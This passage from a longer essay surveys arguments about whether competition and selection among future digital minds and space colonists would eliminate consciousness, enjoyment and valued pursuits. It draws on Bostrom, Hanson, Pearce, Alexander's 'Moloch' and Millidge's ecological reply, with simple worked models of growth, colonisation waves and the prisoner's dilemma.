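Bostrom's modest conclusion also has limited practical use, because a scenario that nobody can rule out might have a probability of one in two or one in a million, and he does not say which. The conclusion is enough to undermine complacency, but not to justify a remedy as burdensome as the one he goes on to discuss, a world order strong enough to tax outsourcing and other fitness-raising habits.

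### Play and art as costly signals

Biology offers one reason for hope. A peacock's tail is a burden that a sickly bird could not sustain, so it is good evidence of health to a peahen. Some things people value, such as wit, music and dancing, may have begun in a similar way, because they are hard to do well and so advertise a good brain and body. If future minds also had to prove their quality to one another, competition might preserve such pursuits. Bostrom calls such behaviour flamboyant display and gives three reasons for not relying on it.

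Many of nature's most extravagant displays exist to attract mates. Minds that reproduce by copying themselves don't need mates, so they would have much less reason for display. But an emulation looking for a lender, an employer or an ally would still need to demonstrate its qualities.

Bostrom adds that there may be less wasteful ways to prove it. A bank deciding on a loan today cares more about the applicant's accounts than his watch. Digital minds could go further and hire an auditor to examine their records, test them in a simulated environment or read their source code. The result would still be hard to fake, which makes a signal trustworthy, but an honest applicant would not have to spend years learning the violin. This works especially well for copies, because an auditor who has tested one of them knows a good deal about the rest. It works less well for the emulations that Hanson describes,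 whose code nobody understands. A mind might also have good reason to keep its code private, since a rival who could read it might discover its weaknesses or the lowest wage it would accept. Display would still have some use where audits are unavailable or unwelcome.

Even then, the display might be worthless in itself, because a signal has to use up resources but doesn't have to be beautiful. The Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest held potlatch ceremonies in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own property to win status. Bostrom regards the tallest skyscrapers and longest yachts as modern equivalents, and gang violence is a form of display that is actively harmful. This reply is the hardest of Bostrom's to answer. It also applies to displays that look valuable from outside, because a mind could compose excellent music to impress investors without anyone enjoying it.

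### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom's claim that competition might eliminate eudaemonic agents can mean that they die out, or that they become an ever smaller share of a growing total even as their numbers rise. Suppose that eudaemonic agents and pure growers start in equal numbers. The growers reinvest everything and grow by 5% per period, while the eudaemonic agents grow by 4% because they spend the rest on living well. After 296 periods, the total has grown about a millionfold. The eudaemonic agents have fallen from half of the total to under 6%, but there are 110,000 times as many of them as at the start.

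Whether this is a disaster depends partly on what, if anything, the growers experience. If they are unconscious, the good lives all still exist, and there are far more of them than before. The loss is whatever somebody might have done with the other 94% of the resources. That missed opportunity could be enormous, but nobody experiences it. If the growers are miserable, the same shares mean there are seventeen wretched lives for each happy one, and most people would call that a catastrophe however large the happy minority became.

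It also matters whether the eudaemonic minority can keep what it has. Growth must slow eventually, and once the total population is fixed, a group that loses share also loses members. If eudaemonic agents rent their computers, growers can outbid them, as Shulman's superorganisms would outbid ordinary emulations. If they own their computers outright and nobody can take them away, they can live on their income for as long as the hardware can be kept running, however fast others want to grow.

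A reader in the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 18* proposed a legal system of roughly this kind. Each family of copies would count as one citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. It could make as many copies as it liked but would have to support them itself. Another reader objected that families which devoted less to competing would have to defend their share against those which devoted more, and that the attacks could be military or political, or could target their software or beliefs. The first reader replied that he was assuming a monopoly of force that kept the peace. The objector pointed out that this amounts to a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

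The objection shows that a shrinking share is safe only while the majority respects the minority's property, and the majority here would be agents that selection had favoured for acquiring things. It doesn't show that shares must fall to zero. Small and unwarlike countries have survived next to large ones without a world government, though usually with allies and not for millions of years.

### Whether selection would remove consciousness

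Selection removes a trait when a variant without it does the same work with fewer resources. So the outsourcers' world could arise only if consciousness uses resources, its benefits don't make up for that use, and an equally able mind without it is possible and eventually appears. Under those conditions, even a small advantage could be enough. If unconscious minds multiplied just 0.1% faster per period than conscious ones, they would grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 4,600 periods, or less than thirteen years if a period is a day.

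Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against thinking that a mind could be equally able without consciousness. Humans presumably evolved consciousness because it did something for them. If that function was closely tied to having a sophisticated model of oneself and tracking one's own internal states, he thinks AIs would very probably become conscious too, because they face similar problems. A mind that did not know what it knew, or what it was in the middle of doing, would compete poorly. He also notes that people talk about being conscious. If they are talking about actual consciousness, it must affect what they say, so removing it would change their behavior.

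None of this shows that consciousness is the most efficient way of getting the effect. Carlsmith asks us to imagine finding a species that flies without feathers. Consciousness may likewise be one of many solutions to the problems that brains face, and an AI might use another. Or it may be a spandrel, a by-product that evolution never selected for its own sake. He compares people who build AIs without understanding consciousness to people who, without understanding flight, build a machine with wings and a beak that may look very like a bird but probably will not fly.

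These possibilities have different consequences for an emulation and for an AI built from scratch. If consciousness is a by-product of how human brains are organised, an AI with a different organisation might never have it. But an emulation copies that organisation. If emulations can be conscious at all, a by-product that uses no extra resources would survive in them for as long as the organisation did, because removing it would save nothing. Selection would threaten it indirectly, when engineers found a better organisation that happened to lack it. This fits Bostrom's story quite well, since his uploads replace one faculty after another for unrelated reasons, without ever deciding to give up consciousness.

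It is harder to say whether a self-model would survive the outsourcing. A cluster of modules that competes for resources must track its assets and commitments and notice when a part has failed, so it would need a self-model of some sort. If every self-modelling system is conscious, outsourcing would only move consciousness from the upload to the cluster. But a company also keeps accounts, monitors its departments and plans for its future, and few people think it has feelings of its own. Bostrom uses companies and states as examples of complex systems that we value only for what they do for the people in them. So either a company's kind of self-modelling is not enough for consciousness, or many more things are conscious than we suppose. Defenders of the self-model view need to say what sort of self-model counts, and Carlsmith does not claim to know.

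The question may not have a definite answer if the view Carlsmith calls deflationary physicalism is right. This view holds that consciousness is a matter of how we classify physical systems, much as life turned out to be. A computer pattern that copies itself but has no metabolism is alive in some respects and not in others, and there is no further fact about whether it is alive. If the same is true of consciousness, selection might keep the capacity to report on one's own states and remove something else, and it would be up to us to decide which of them we had wanted to save. Carlsmith takes this view seriously but cannot quite believe it, because it seems to him to leave him out of the universe.

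Carlsmith expects the winners of a contest for the universe to be godlike minds, though they might not be conscious, rather than the mindless blight that people who worry about competition often imagine. Locusts and cancers are bad at long-term competition, and a cancer usually dies with its host. The winners would need spaceships and an excellent grasp of physics. Their intelligence would be some comfort to people who think that intelligence brings consciousness with it, but not to people who accept Bostrom's first scenario.

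### Whether selection would remove enjoyment

Pleasure raises a different problem, because it plainly affects what people do and may well make them work better. In the section of *Superintelligence* headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns readers against projecting their own feelings onto an emulated worker. Most people would hate to work all the time and never see their families again, but that is little evidence of how a mind fitted for the job by selection or surgery would feel. How people feel at work today is somewhat better evidence, but still limited, because the digital equivalent of a drug could set an emulation's mood directly. In an unregulated market, the worker's owner would choose whichever mood was most profitable.

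Bostrom finds no firm answer to the question of which moods are productive. Human beings seem to be at least moderately happy on average, which suggests that some happiness was useful to our ancestors, but perhaps for reasons that would no longer apply. Cheerful people may have been popular because they seemed healthy and successful, in which case cheerfulness is another costly signal and could disappear with the rest. Perhaps an anxious determination to avoid mistakes would get more done in most jobs. He asks the reader to imagine running up a steep treadmill with aching lungs and seeing on a timer that the next break, which will also be death, is 49 years away. But emulations would not need to be ill or injured, and if joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive state of mind, their world might be close to paradise.

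There is some reason to doubt the treadmill. Anxiety suits some tasks, but it is distracting, and workers who want to do their jobs are easier to manage than workers who want to escape. An owner who could set workers' moods at will would have little reason to choose agony unless it worked better than enthusiasm. This reasoning does not protect leisure, because an hour of play takes an hour away from work however cheerful the player is, while being cheerful at work may not reduce output at all. Selection is therefore a much greater threat to the activities on Bostrom's list than to pleasure as such, and in the most plausible version of his second scenario the workers are content.

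A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, should not consider that version a dystopia. Bostrom's complaint that the world would lack love, humour and philosophy makes sense only if these have value beyond the pleasure they give. Two readers of *Superintelligence 18* had a similar disagreement about comfort. One argued that emulations that cared about pleasant surroundings would lose out to emulations that thought only about the job. The other replied that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. That is probably true of wallpaper, which uses almost none of a digital mind's resources, but it doesn't apply to friendship, which takes a lot of time and attention.

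The same page quotes Hanson's appeal for patience. He compares people who reject such futures to parents who disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for taking a job with a cigarette company. He says such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their deepest values. Foragers looked down on the lives of farmers, and farmers on those of factory workers. Hanson advises readers to first see the new era as its typical residents do, including what they enjoy and take pride in, and then to disown them if they still want to.

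Hanson's test is useful for judging the contented workers' lives, since we might find that they had replaced friendship and art with pleasures we had failed to imagine. But it is of no use in the outsourcers' world, where there is no point of view to take up. And if owners have designed the residents to approve of their own lives, that approval is weaker evidence that the lives are good than the approval of a farmer or factory worker, whose feelings nobody had adjusted.

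### Pearce's happier descendants

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, predicts that selection will work in the opposite direction. He argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that parents will soon choose their children's genes, first by screening embryos and later by editing them. Because hardly anyone would choose a depressive child, the hedonic set-point, the level a person's mood tends to return to after good or bad news, would rise with each generation. Pearce calls this a new kind of selection pressure, which replaces the genetic lottery of natural reproduction. Adults would also edit themselves, and he thinks they could eventually make unpleasant experience impossible by removing the molecules it depends on.

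Bostrom and Pearce disagree mainly about who does the selecting. In Pearce's scenario, parents want a child whose life goes well, while the owners in *Superintelligence* want a return on their investment. Both groups would shape the minds they order to suit their own purposes. Pearce's mechanism could be powerful, since nearly all parents would push the same way in every generation. But the happy lineages would also need to have as many descendants as the others. Pearce himself applies this test to the philosopher David Benatar's argument that people should stop having children. He replies that selection pressure must defeat the plea, since those who accept it leave no descendants. If very contented people were less ambitious or had smaller families, the same reasoning would count against them.

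One of Pearce's own examples shows how ability and suffering can be connected. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same enhancement could add a variant of a second gene that dulls pain. If that worked, people could learn faster without feeling more pain. But a technology that can separate pain from learning might also separate enjoyment from work, and an employer could use it to remove any pleasure that did not make workers more productive.

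Pearce expects the inherited changes to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and he agrees that software is much quicker to edit, test and copy. Competition among uploads could be over before his programme had properly begun. This does not worry him, because he does not think uploads would be our successors. He writes that, as far as anyone can tell, digital computers are "still zombies", meaning that they process information but feel nothing. He also holds that consciousness does essential computational work in living brains, and that unconscious machines will never match the full range of what conscious organisms can do.

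If Pearce is right that digital minds would be zombies but wrong about their limits, his view is more alarming than Bostrom's. A digital economy would lack consciousness from the first upload, without any outsourcing, and biological minds would have to compete with it. His optimism therefore rests on the claim that consciousness is indispensable. He notes that our most intense experiences, such as agony and blind panic, are among the most ancient, while we can barely detect the experience that accompanies advanced thought in words. He presents this as a puzzle for those who think that awareness grows with intelligence, but it also makes his own claim harder to defend, because demand in an economy of digital minds would mostly be for advanced thought.

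## Hanson's race to colonise space

A government can enforce limits on copying only on minds within its reach. Settlers who left for other stars at a large fraction of light speed would soon be beyond it, and nobody would own the resources ahead of them. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked how such settlers would behave after competing to colonise space for a very long time. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens, but he thought the answer might also describe our own descendants.

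In Hanson's scenario, space is a commons, a resource that anyone may use and nobody owns. In a fishery without quotas, a crew that throws back a young fish usually leaves it for another crew to catch. Hanson's colonists have the same reason not to conserve a star's resources, since other colonists could take whatever they left.

### How long to grow and how far to fly

In the model, space is almost empty except for "oases" such as stars. A ship, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an oasis and builds a colony from what it finds there. The colony later launches its own seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has the same designs.

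Each colony chooses how many years to grow before launching (s), how far to send its seeds (x), how fast they fly (v) and how well to protect them. If a seed takes δ years to stop, one generation lasts

T = s + δ + x/v,

and the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. Let R be what the colony can spend on seeds after s years, C the cost of a seed, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. The expected number of survivors is then

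G = R/(C × A).

The fastest sustainable lineage maximises x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. At the frontier G is exactly 1, because a colony with two surviving seeds could have launched earlier or aimed further and still had a descendant. A lineage that did so would pull ahead.

Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that half of them perish in every ten light years, and that stopping takes no time. A young colony can build only a few seeds, and an old one has used up its best materials:

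| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 50 light years | 150 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 million | 200 light years | 500 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 8.4 million | 230 light years | 660 | 0.35 |

Of these three, the colony that leaves after a century wins. Hanson proves more generally that if the danger per light year is constant, no colony at the leading edge launches until its growth has begun to slow.

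Suppose the colony with a million seeds kept half its wealth for its own enjoyment. It would launch half as many seeds, its one surviving seed would travel 190 light years instead of 200, and its lineage would advance about 1% more slowly. Over a billion light years, it would fall about ten million light years behind, four times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. The lineage that spends all its wealth on seeds at every stop therefore reaches nearly every new site first. It goes through about five million generations to do so, and none of them keeps any wealth for itself.

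### What the front leaves behind

Far from its origin, the frontier settles into a wave that keeps its shape and moves at a constant speed w. Hanson's equations give

1/w = 1/v + m/g,

where m is the rate at which seeds perish per light year and g is the colony's growth rate when it launches. The wave is slower than the seeds because every lineage has to stop and rebuild. Colonies that fall behind through bad luck find more of the good sites taken. They accept poorer ones, stay longer and send out more seeds, but they are still in a hurry, and there is a rate of growth below which they will not stay.

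That limit determines which resources the colonists leave behind. In the example, if leaving after a century is optimal, the growth rate at launch is about 14% a year, and the leading colonists have no use for anything that yields less growth. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. He suggests that capturing most of a star's light, or extracting its mass, may be too slow to interest such colonists.

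The title of Hanson's paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", suggests more destruction than his model shows. Hanson does not estimate what share of all resources the race would consume. A colony that lived on starlight for a century would use at most a hundred-millionth of the lifetime output of a star that shines for ten billion years. The loss would be far greater if colonists could quickly convert a star's mass into energy, but nobody knows whether they could.

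### Waste without selection, and selection without waste

The story combines two mechanisms that can operate separately. One is an incentive to waste resources, which can operate even when nobody's values change and everyone can foresee the result. Suppose two settlers with admirable values both want a third, unclaimed system. In economists' standard model of a contest, each party's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending, and each does best by spending a quarter of the prize's value. The two then divide the system equally, as they could have done without spending anything, and have used up half its value. With ten rivals, 90% is lost.

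The other mechanism is selection, which needs no foresight. *The Great Filter*, Hanson's essay on the absence of aliens, states that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. Hanson (2008) points out in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that a colonist may think winning requires too much sacrifice and be happy to lose. But the frontier will then consist of the descendants of colonists who thought otherwise, and they will have few luxuries even if each of them finds their way of life worthwhile.

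Besides variation and heredity, this kind of selection needs enough generations for differences between colonists to affect the outcome. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions together will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He considers that good for such a long-range forecast.

### Property rights, treaties and delay

Secure property rights would deal with both mechanisms. If every site had an owner before anyone left, arriving first would gain nothing, so far-sighted rivals would have no reason to waste resources, and fast lineages would not multiply at the expense of slow ones. But these rights would be hard to enforce. In a mailing-list exchange in March 1998, Wei Dai suggested that nearby colonists could police one another. Hanson replied that property rights could only slow the colonisation wave, and that the resources needed to catch anyone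 who slipped ahead of it would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI with the power to enforce a short list of rules. The AI would stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself, and it could enforce limits on racing. Obedience to the rules would not vary between probes, so selection could not erode it. Forethought admits that a flaw shared by all the copies would endanger every colony at once, and that bad rules might become permanent. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce nothing else.

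Forethought took the idea from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises the scenario on different grounds, arguing that permanent rights over the cosmos would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed before advanced AI. This objection is about who would own the stars, and an equal division would stop the race just as well, although the critic also dislikes the prospect of some people buying up other people's galaxies.

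A treaty to travel slowly and use few resources would benefit rivals who can foresee how much a race would waste. In the contest for the third system, each signatory would save a quarter of the system's value. But the treaty would do much less to counter selection. If one colony abandons the treaty after a thousand generations, its descendants take the frontier and the signatories cannot catch them. The treaty therefore has to bind the colonists' descendants as firmly as the colonists, which in practice requires something like Forethought's enforcer.

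Delay removes neither mechanism, since the race could start just as fiercely a century later. Its value is that everyone stays within reach while they negotiate, and it may cost very little. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates when a later but faster ship overtakes an earlier one. If the trip is L long, the speeds are v₁ and v₂, and the faster ship leaves d years later, it arrives first when

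L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

On a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, travelling one part in a billion faster saves about a year, which makes up for waiting a year for that improvement. So nobody gains much by rushing while technology is still improving. Hanson adds that during that time a richer and more advanced home system could overrun anyone who had left early to escape the rules.

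Both safeguards weaken as progress slows. Forethought suggests waiting until technology is nearly mature, so that the rule-makers know which dangers to cover, but by then nobody could overtake a ship that had left secretly, so somebody would have to guard the launch sites. Sandberg notes that a weaker group has reason to leave early and in secret, because it would lose an open race once technology is mature.

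### Whether spending more would win anything

Sandberg doubts that the race would consume much, because speed has a ceiling. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Burning half the mass gives 87% of light speed, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. Nobody can be 1% faster than a rival who already travels at more than about 99% of light speed. Against a rival at 99.99%, the greatest possible lead over a billion light years is 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy.

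Ships made of ordinary matter would have to stay below the speed ceiling anyway, because grains of dust would hit them like bombs and the thin gas between the stars would act as a beam of radiation. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cubic probe would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long, thin one could go faster. Once a civilisation has enough fuel to reach the practical limit, more is of little use, and he concludes that the energy spent on speed would be very small compared with the energy within the settlers' reach.

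This is a strong reply to the picture of colonists burning galaxies for fuel, but a weaker one to Hanson's model, in which colonists also have to stop along the way. If the seeds in the table flew at light speed, the wave would still move at only two-thirds of that speed, and a colony that kept half its wealth would lose nearly 2% of its speed instead of 1%. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes models of expansion between galaxies in which the front's speed also depends on both the ships and the time spent harvesting energy. Sandberg grants that rivals at the speed limit might spend their resources on huge fleets of probes as "lottery tickets", which would bring back the contest in which half the prize disappears.

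The disagreement is therefore largely about the length of a single hop. In earlier work, Sandberg and a colleague argued that a small part of one solar system would be enough to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and that each probe could then settle the stars around it. With few stops on the way, there would be few generations for selection to work on. Faster ships would still arrive first, but new and more reckless types would have little chance to arise, particularly if error-correcting codes protected the colonists' instructions. If long trips destroy nearly every probe, Hanson's many short hops describe colonisation better. As of August 2026, Forethought still calls the scale of the waste "pretty unclear".

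Slow travel would also reduce the advantage of burning resources for speed. The simulations in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) assigned random strategies to civilisations in a model Milky Way, ranging from parasites on their surroundings to partners with them. The parasites did better only when travel between stars was fast enough. Otherwise the partners won, much as slow-breeding species do on remote islands. The paper predicts that partners will predominate in our galaxy because fast travel needs so much energy. Together with Sandberg's calculation, this suggests that burning resources for speed is most advantageous at intermediate speeds, when ships are fast enough to race but not yet close to the limit, although the two models differ too much for that to be more than a guess.

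### Who would keep the territory behind the front

The lineage that leads the frontier would not necessarily hold the territory behind it. Hanson noted in 1998 that a wave moving at 79% of the leader's speed covers about half the leader's volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. By the same rule, a lineage that is 1% slower covers 97%. It would arrive after the most easily used resources were gone, but if the leaders had moved on, the starlight and most of the matter would still be there.

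In his 2008 chapter, Hanson considers what happens if the leading colonists leave a few settlers behind. Selection against this is weak, since it puts a lineage at almost no disadvantage, and the settlers could soon fill the empty sites around them. If even a modest colony can repel invaders, as Hanson assumes, they would hold the region for a very long time. Competition would not have determined how they lived, so they might build anything, including the leisurely societies that could never have reached the front. However, they would be descended from the racers and might not have inherited any wish for leisure.

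Civilisations that foresee the race can choose not to join it. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that the losses from conquest in space would outweigh the gains and that conquest would lead to Hanson's burning of the commons, so advanced civilisations would probably choose another path early in their history. This incentive is real, but it prevents the race only if nearly every civilisation acts on it. In the models that *The Search for Technosignatures* describes, one ambitious civilisation among hundreds of galaxies is enough to start an aggressive expansion.

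Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that partial agreement would still save some resources, because regions that coordinated internally would need to race only at their borders and might leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said a model was needed to find out. If Wei Dai was right, larger regions would waste proportionally less, because a region ten times as wide has a tenth as much border for its volume. Even so, neighbours would have reason to agree only if they regarded burnt resources as a loss, so an agent that wanted to burn resources as an end in itself would have no reason to sign.

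## Alexander's Moloch and the reply from ecology

Hanson's colonists burn through resources because any lineage that holds back falls behind, whatever its members would prefer. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, argued that the same thing happens throughout nature and society, and that advancing technology will make it worse. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, an ancient demon, stands for whatever fills civilisation with prisons and smokestacks that nobody seems to want. Alexander uses it for the competitive process itself, which has no mind and nobody in charge.

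Alexander's argument begins with competitors who all want the same thing, such as profit, territory or offspring. If one of them gains an advantage by giving up something else it values, the rest have to make the same sacrifice or disappear. Once they have all done so, nobody is ahead any longer, but they have all lost what they gave up. This can then happen with other values, as long as anyone can find another one to trade away.

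### A polluted lake and an island of rats

Alexander gives fourteen examples, among them arms races, sweatshops and cancer. One comes from his critique of libertarianism, *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If k farms do without filters, a farm with a filter earns 700 − k dollars and a farm without one earns 1,000 − k.

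Suppose that every farm runs a filter and earns $700. One farmer, Steve, disconnects his. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699, so others follow him. When 400 have done so, the polluters earn $600, less than the $700 they earned with filters, and the farmers who still run filters earn $300. Each farmer who disconnects still saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so the rest follow until no filters are left and nobody earns anything.

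Steve now proposes a pact. Everyone signs except one farmer, Mike, who earns $999, and the others gradually copy him. Alexander concludes that somebody has to force the farmers to use filters. However, the pact fails partly because of its terms. If it took effect only once all thousand had signed, Mike would earn nothing by refusing, so he would have good reason to sign. A smaller group could also benefit from using filters. When m farms run them, each of those farms earns m − 300, so any group of more than 300 does better than it would with no filters on the lake. But a farmer who had signed could still switch his filter off at night, so somebody would have to check. As evidence that voluntary restraint fails, Alexander cites the northern cod fishery, which collapsed because no fisherman wanted to leave fish for his competitors. He adds that fisheries with government quotas have done much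 better.

In another example, rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation die. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses slightly fewer of its members. Suppose it starts with 100 rats and outbreeds the artists by 2% per generation. It makes up half the population after about 230 generations, and after about 700 only one artist remains. The sect has gained nothing, since the same food still supports ten thousand rats. A sect that limited its families or saved nuts for later would die out as the artists did, while a sect of cannibals might take over.

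The farmers on the lake lose their profits without any selection. The same thousand farmers remain at the end, and all of them would vote for a rule requiring filters. In the rat example, selection has eliminated the rats that would have voted for art. Carlsmith has complained that the essay merges two problems, and these two examples do call for different remedies. An enforceable agreement would rescue the farmers at once, but the rats would need one that also bound every later generation.

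### What has held the process back

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already reduced everyone to subsistence. The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the few animals that find it feast until faster breeders have used up the surplus. Alexander thinks humanity is living through such a feast, and he borrows Hanson's phrase "dream time" for it.

Physical limits also help. Humans reproduce slowly, and a slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient masters often paid their slaves, treated them well and let them buy their freedom, because an owner cannot easily tell whether a skilled worker is doing his best.

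Another restraint is that some competitions reward serving people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let its coffee become too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and it cannot treat its workers too badly while they have other job options. Alexander thinks this balance is fragile. The owner might find a pesticide that harms customers without their knowing, or a baby boom might bring five applicants for every job. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer needs the workers.

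Coordination is the only one of the four reasons that Alexander calls good. It requires an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments use laws and police, while students can coordinate by shunning cheats. But institutions consist of people who compete for jobs, votes and status, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own.

Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these restraints. Stimulants could keep a slave awake, and satellite tracking could stop him from running away. Minds that copy themselves would face no limit on births and would use up the surplus. Copying would also remove the protection that comes from children rejecting their parents' way of life. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, calculated that a group with eight children per couple could grow from 2% of the population to half of it in three generations. Alexander answers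 that about 80% of very religious children leave their church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of the eight would stay, too few to replace their parents. An exact copy of a believer, however, would start out with the same beliefs.

If machines did every job better than people, most people would have nothing to sell and so no money to spend, and businesses would have no reason to serve them. Better propaganda could do similar damage to democracy by letting politicians win votes without governing well. Only coordination might become stronger, because people can organise more easily online. But it works only when those coordinating hold most of the force, and Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to have more power than everybody else combined. His remedy is to build such an AI with human values and let it suppress all competition permanently, a degree of central control that Hanson distrusts.

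History gives some reason to question the gloomy view of technology. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply on the blog Nintil, observes that innovation got people out of the Malthusian trap without anyone planning the escape. Alexander could reply that a temporary period of abundance would look the same to the people living through it. His case is much stronger for technologies that copy minds or replace workers than for technology in general, because those two directly weaken the restraints on competition.

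Another objection in the same reply is to his comparison of markets with evolution. Firms can see trouble coming and learn from one another, which organisms cannot do. The staff of PayPal and X.com worked hundred-hour weeks to beat each other until the companies merged in 2000. Makers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel to reduce production in an orderly way as demand fell. These examples show that competitors can escape a trap, but a cartel may do so at the expense of its customers, who may benefit from the competition.

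### Why plankton stay diverse

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepts that a world of many competing AIs might become Malthusian but doubts that this would destroy everything of value. In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he pointed to bacteria and plankton, which already live in such a world and compete fiercely for scarce resources. A great many kinds of plankton coexist, even though the ocean looks so similar everywhere that one supreme kind ought to have displaced all the others.

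Millidge gives several reasons. Most abilities bring diminishing returns, so an organism that is already good at something gains little by getting better at it. Each organism also has limited energy, and energy used for defence can't be used for growth, so none can be best at everything and specialists can survive. And every new species creates niches for others that can live on it or alongside it.

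His remaining reason is frequency-dependent selection. When one species does very well, the others gain more by evolving ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. In the earlier example, one type of mind grows by 5% per period and its rivals by 4%. Suppose it grows by 5% only while it is rare, and its growth falls by 0.04 percentage points for each 1% of the population it makes up, because rivals learn to exploit its habits. When it makes up a fraction p of the population, its growth is 5 − 4p per cent, which equals the rivals' 4% when p is one quarter. It gains ground below that share and loses ground above it, so it settles at 25% of the population instead of taking over.

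Digital minds might be especially vulnerable in this way, because a trick that fooled one copy would fool all the others. Millidge compares the process to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone who threatens to dominate them.

However, frequency dependence can also favour whatever is already common. Suppose that copies of one mind work well together because they trust each other, so that their type grows by 3 + 4p per cent, where p is its share of the population. When the type is rare, it grows more slowly than its rivals and its share shrinks. Once it passes a quarter of the population, it grows faster than they do, and its advantage increases with its share until it takes over. Shulman's superorganisms might behave like this. Millidge's argument therefore holds only if exploitation of the common type outweighs the benefits of being common, and evidence from plankton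 cannot show whether that would be true of minds that can share plans and skills.

Diversity is also not quite what Alexander feared losing, since a thousand species of joyless workers would still be diverse. Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values, so he needs a separate argument about creatures that do.

### Kindness as a product of competition

Alexander treats love and art as luxuries that people can enjoy while resources are plentiful. Millidge replies that human beings and their feelings evolved under Malthusian competition, so such competition cannot always be fatal to them. If everyone is fighting alone and a few form a group, the group usually wins. Selection therefore favoured whatever held groups together. On Alexander's island, a sect of rats that shared food and defended one another might have beaten the cannibals.

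Affection and friendship give an animal allies who help it when it is in trouble. Anger makes it punish cheats, and Millidge even defends envy, because it discourages anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Play and curiosity help an animal explore. Other mammals have versions of all these drives, which suggests that they are not unique to humans. Human cultures then turned them into ideas that parents can teach, such as duty, honour and charity. Millidge considers liberalism a late example. It lets people with different beliefs work together, and he thinks this helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

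He also distrusts the abundance that Alexander values. When selection relaxes, traits drift at random, and most random changes produce something neither fit nor worth having.

This account explains kindness within a group well, but it is less convincing for art and philosophy, which Millidge can explain only indirectly, through play, curiosity and the ideas that hold societies together. A trait that arose from competition will also not necessarily survive when the competitors change. One reader who discussed the talk argued that evolution could have solved the same problems with quite different drives, producing tool-using social animals whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

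Another reader distinguished friendship from strategic cooperation. Someone who cooperates strategically will betray an ally as soon as betrayal is more advantageous, while a friend cares about the other person for their own sake. If competition among AIs preserved only strategic cooperation, their society might look peaceful and productive from the outside but would no longer contain friendship. Millidge agreed in reply that the cooperation he expects need not match what people consider good.

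### Repeated dealings and memory

The mathematics behind Millidge's claim comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who will never meet the other again does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. When both reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of 3.

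Now suppose that after every round there is a probability w of playing again, and that one player uses tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move. The other player might cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate, beginning with a defection. The expected totals are 3/(1 − w) for cooperating, 5 + w/(1 − w) for defecting and 5/(1 − w²) for alternating:

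| Probability of another round | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Once w is above two-thirds, cooperating gives the best result. This depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If both knew that the tenth round was the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth to encourage cooperation in the tenth, and so on back to the first round.

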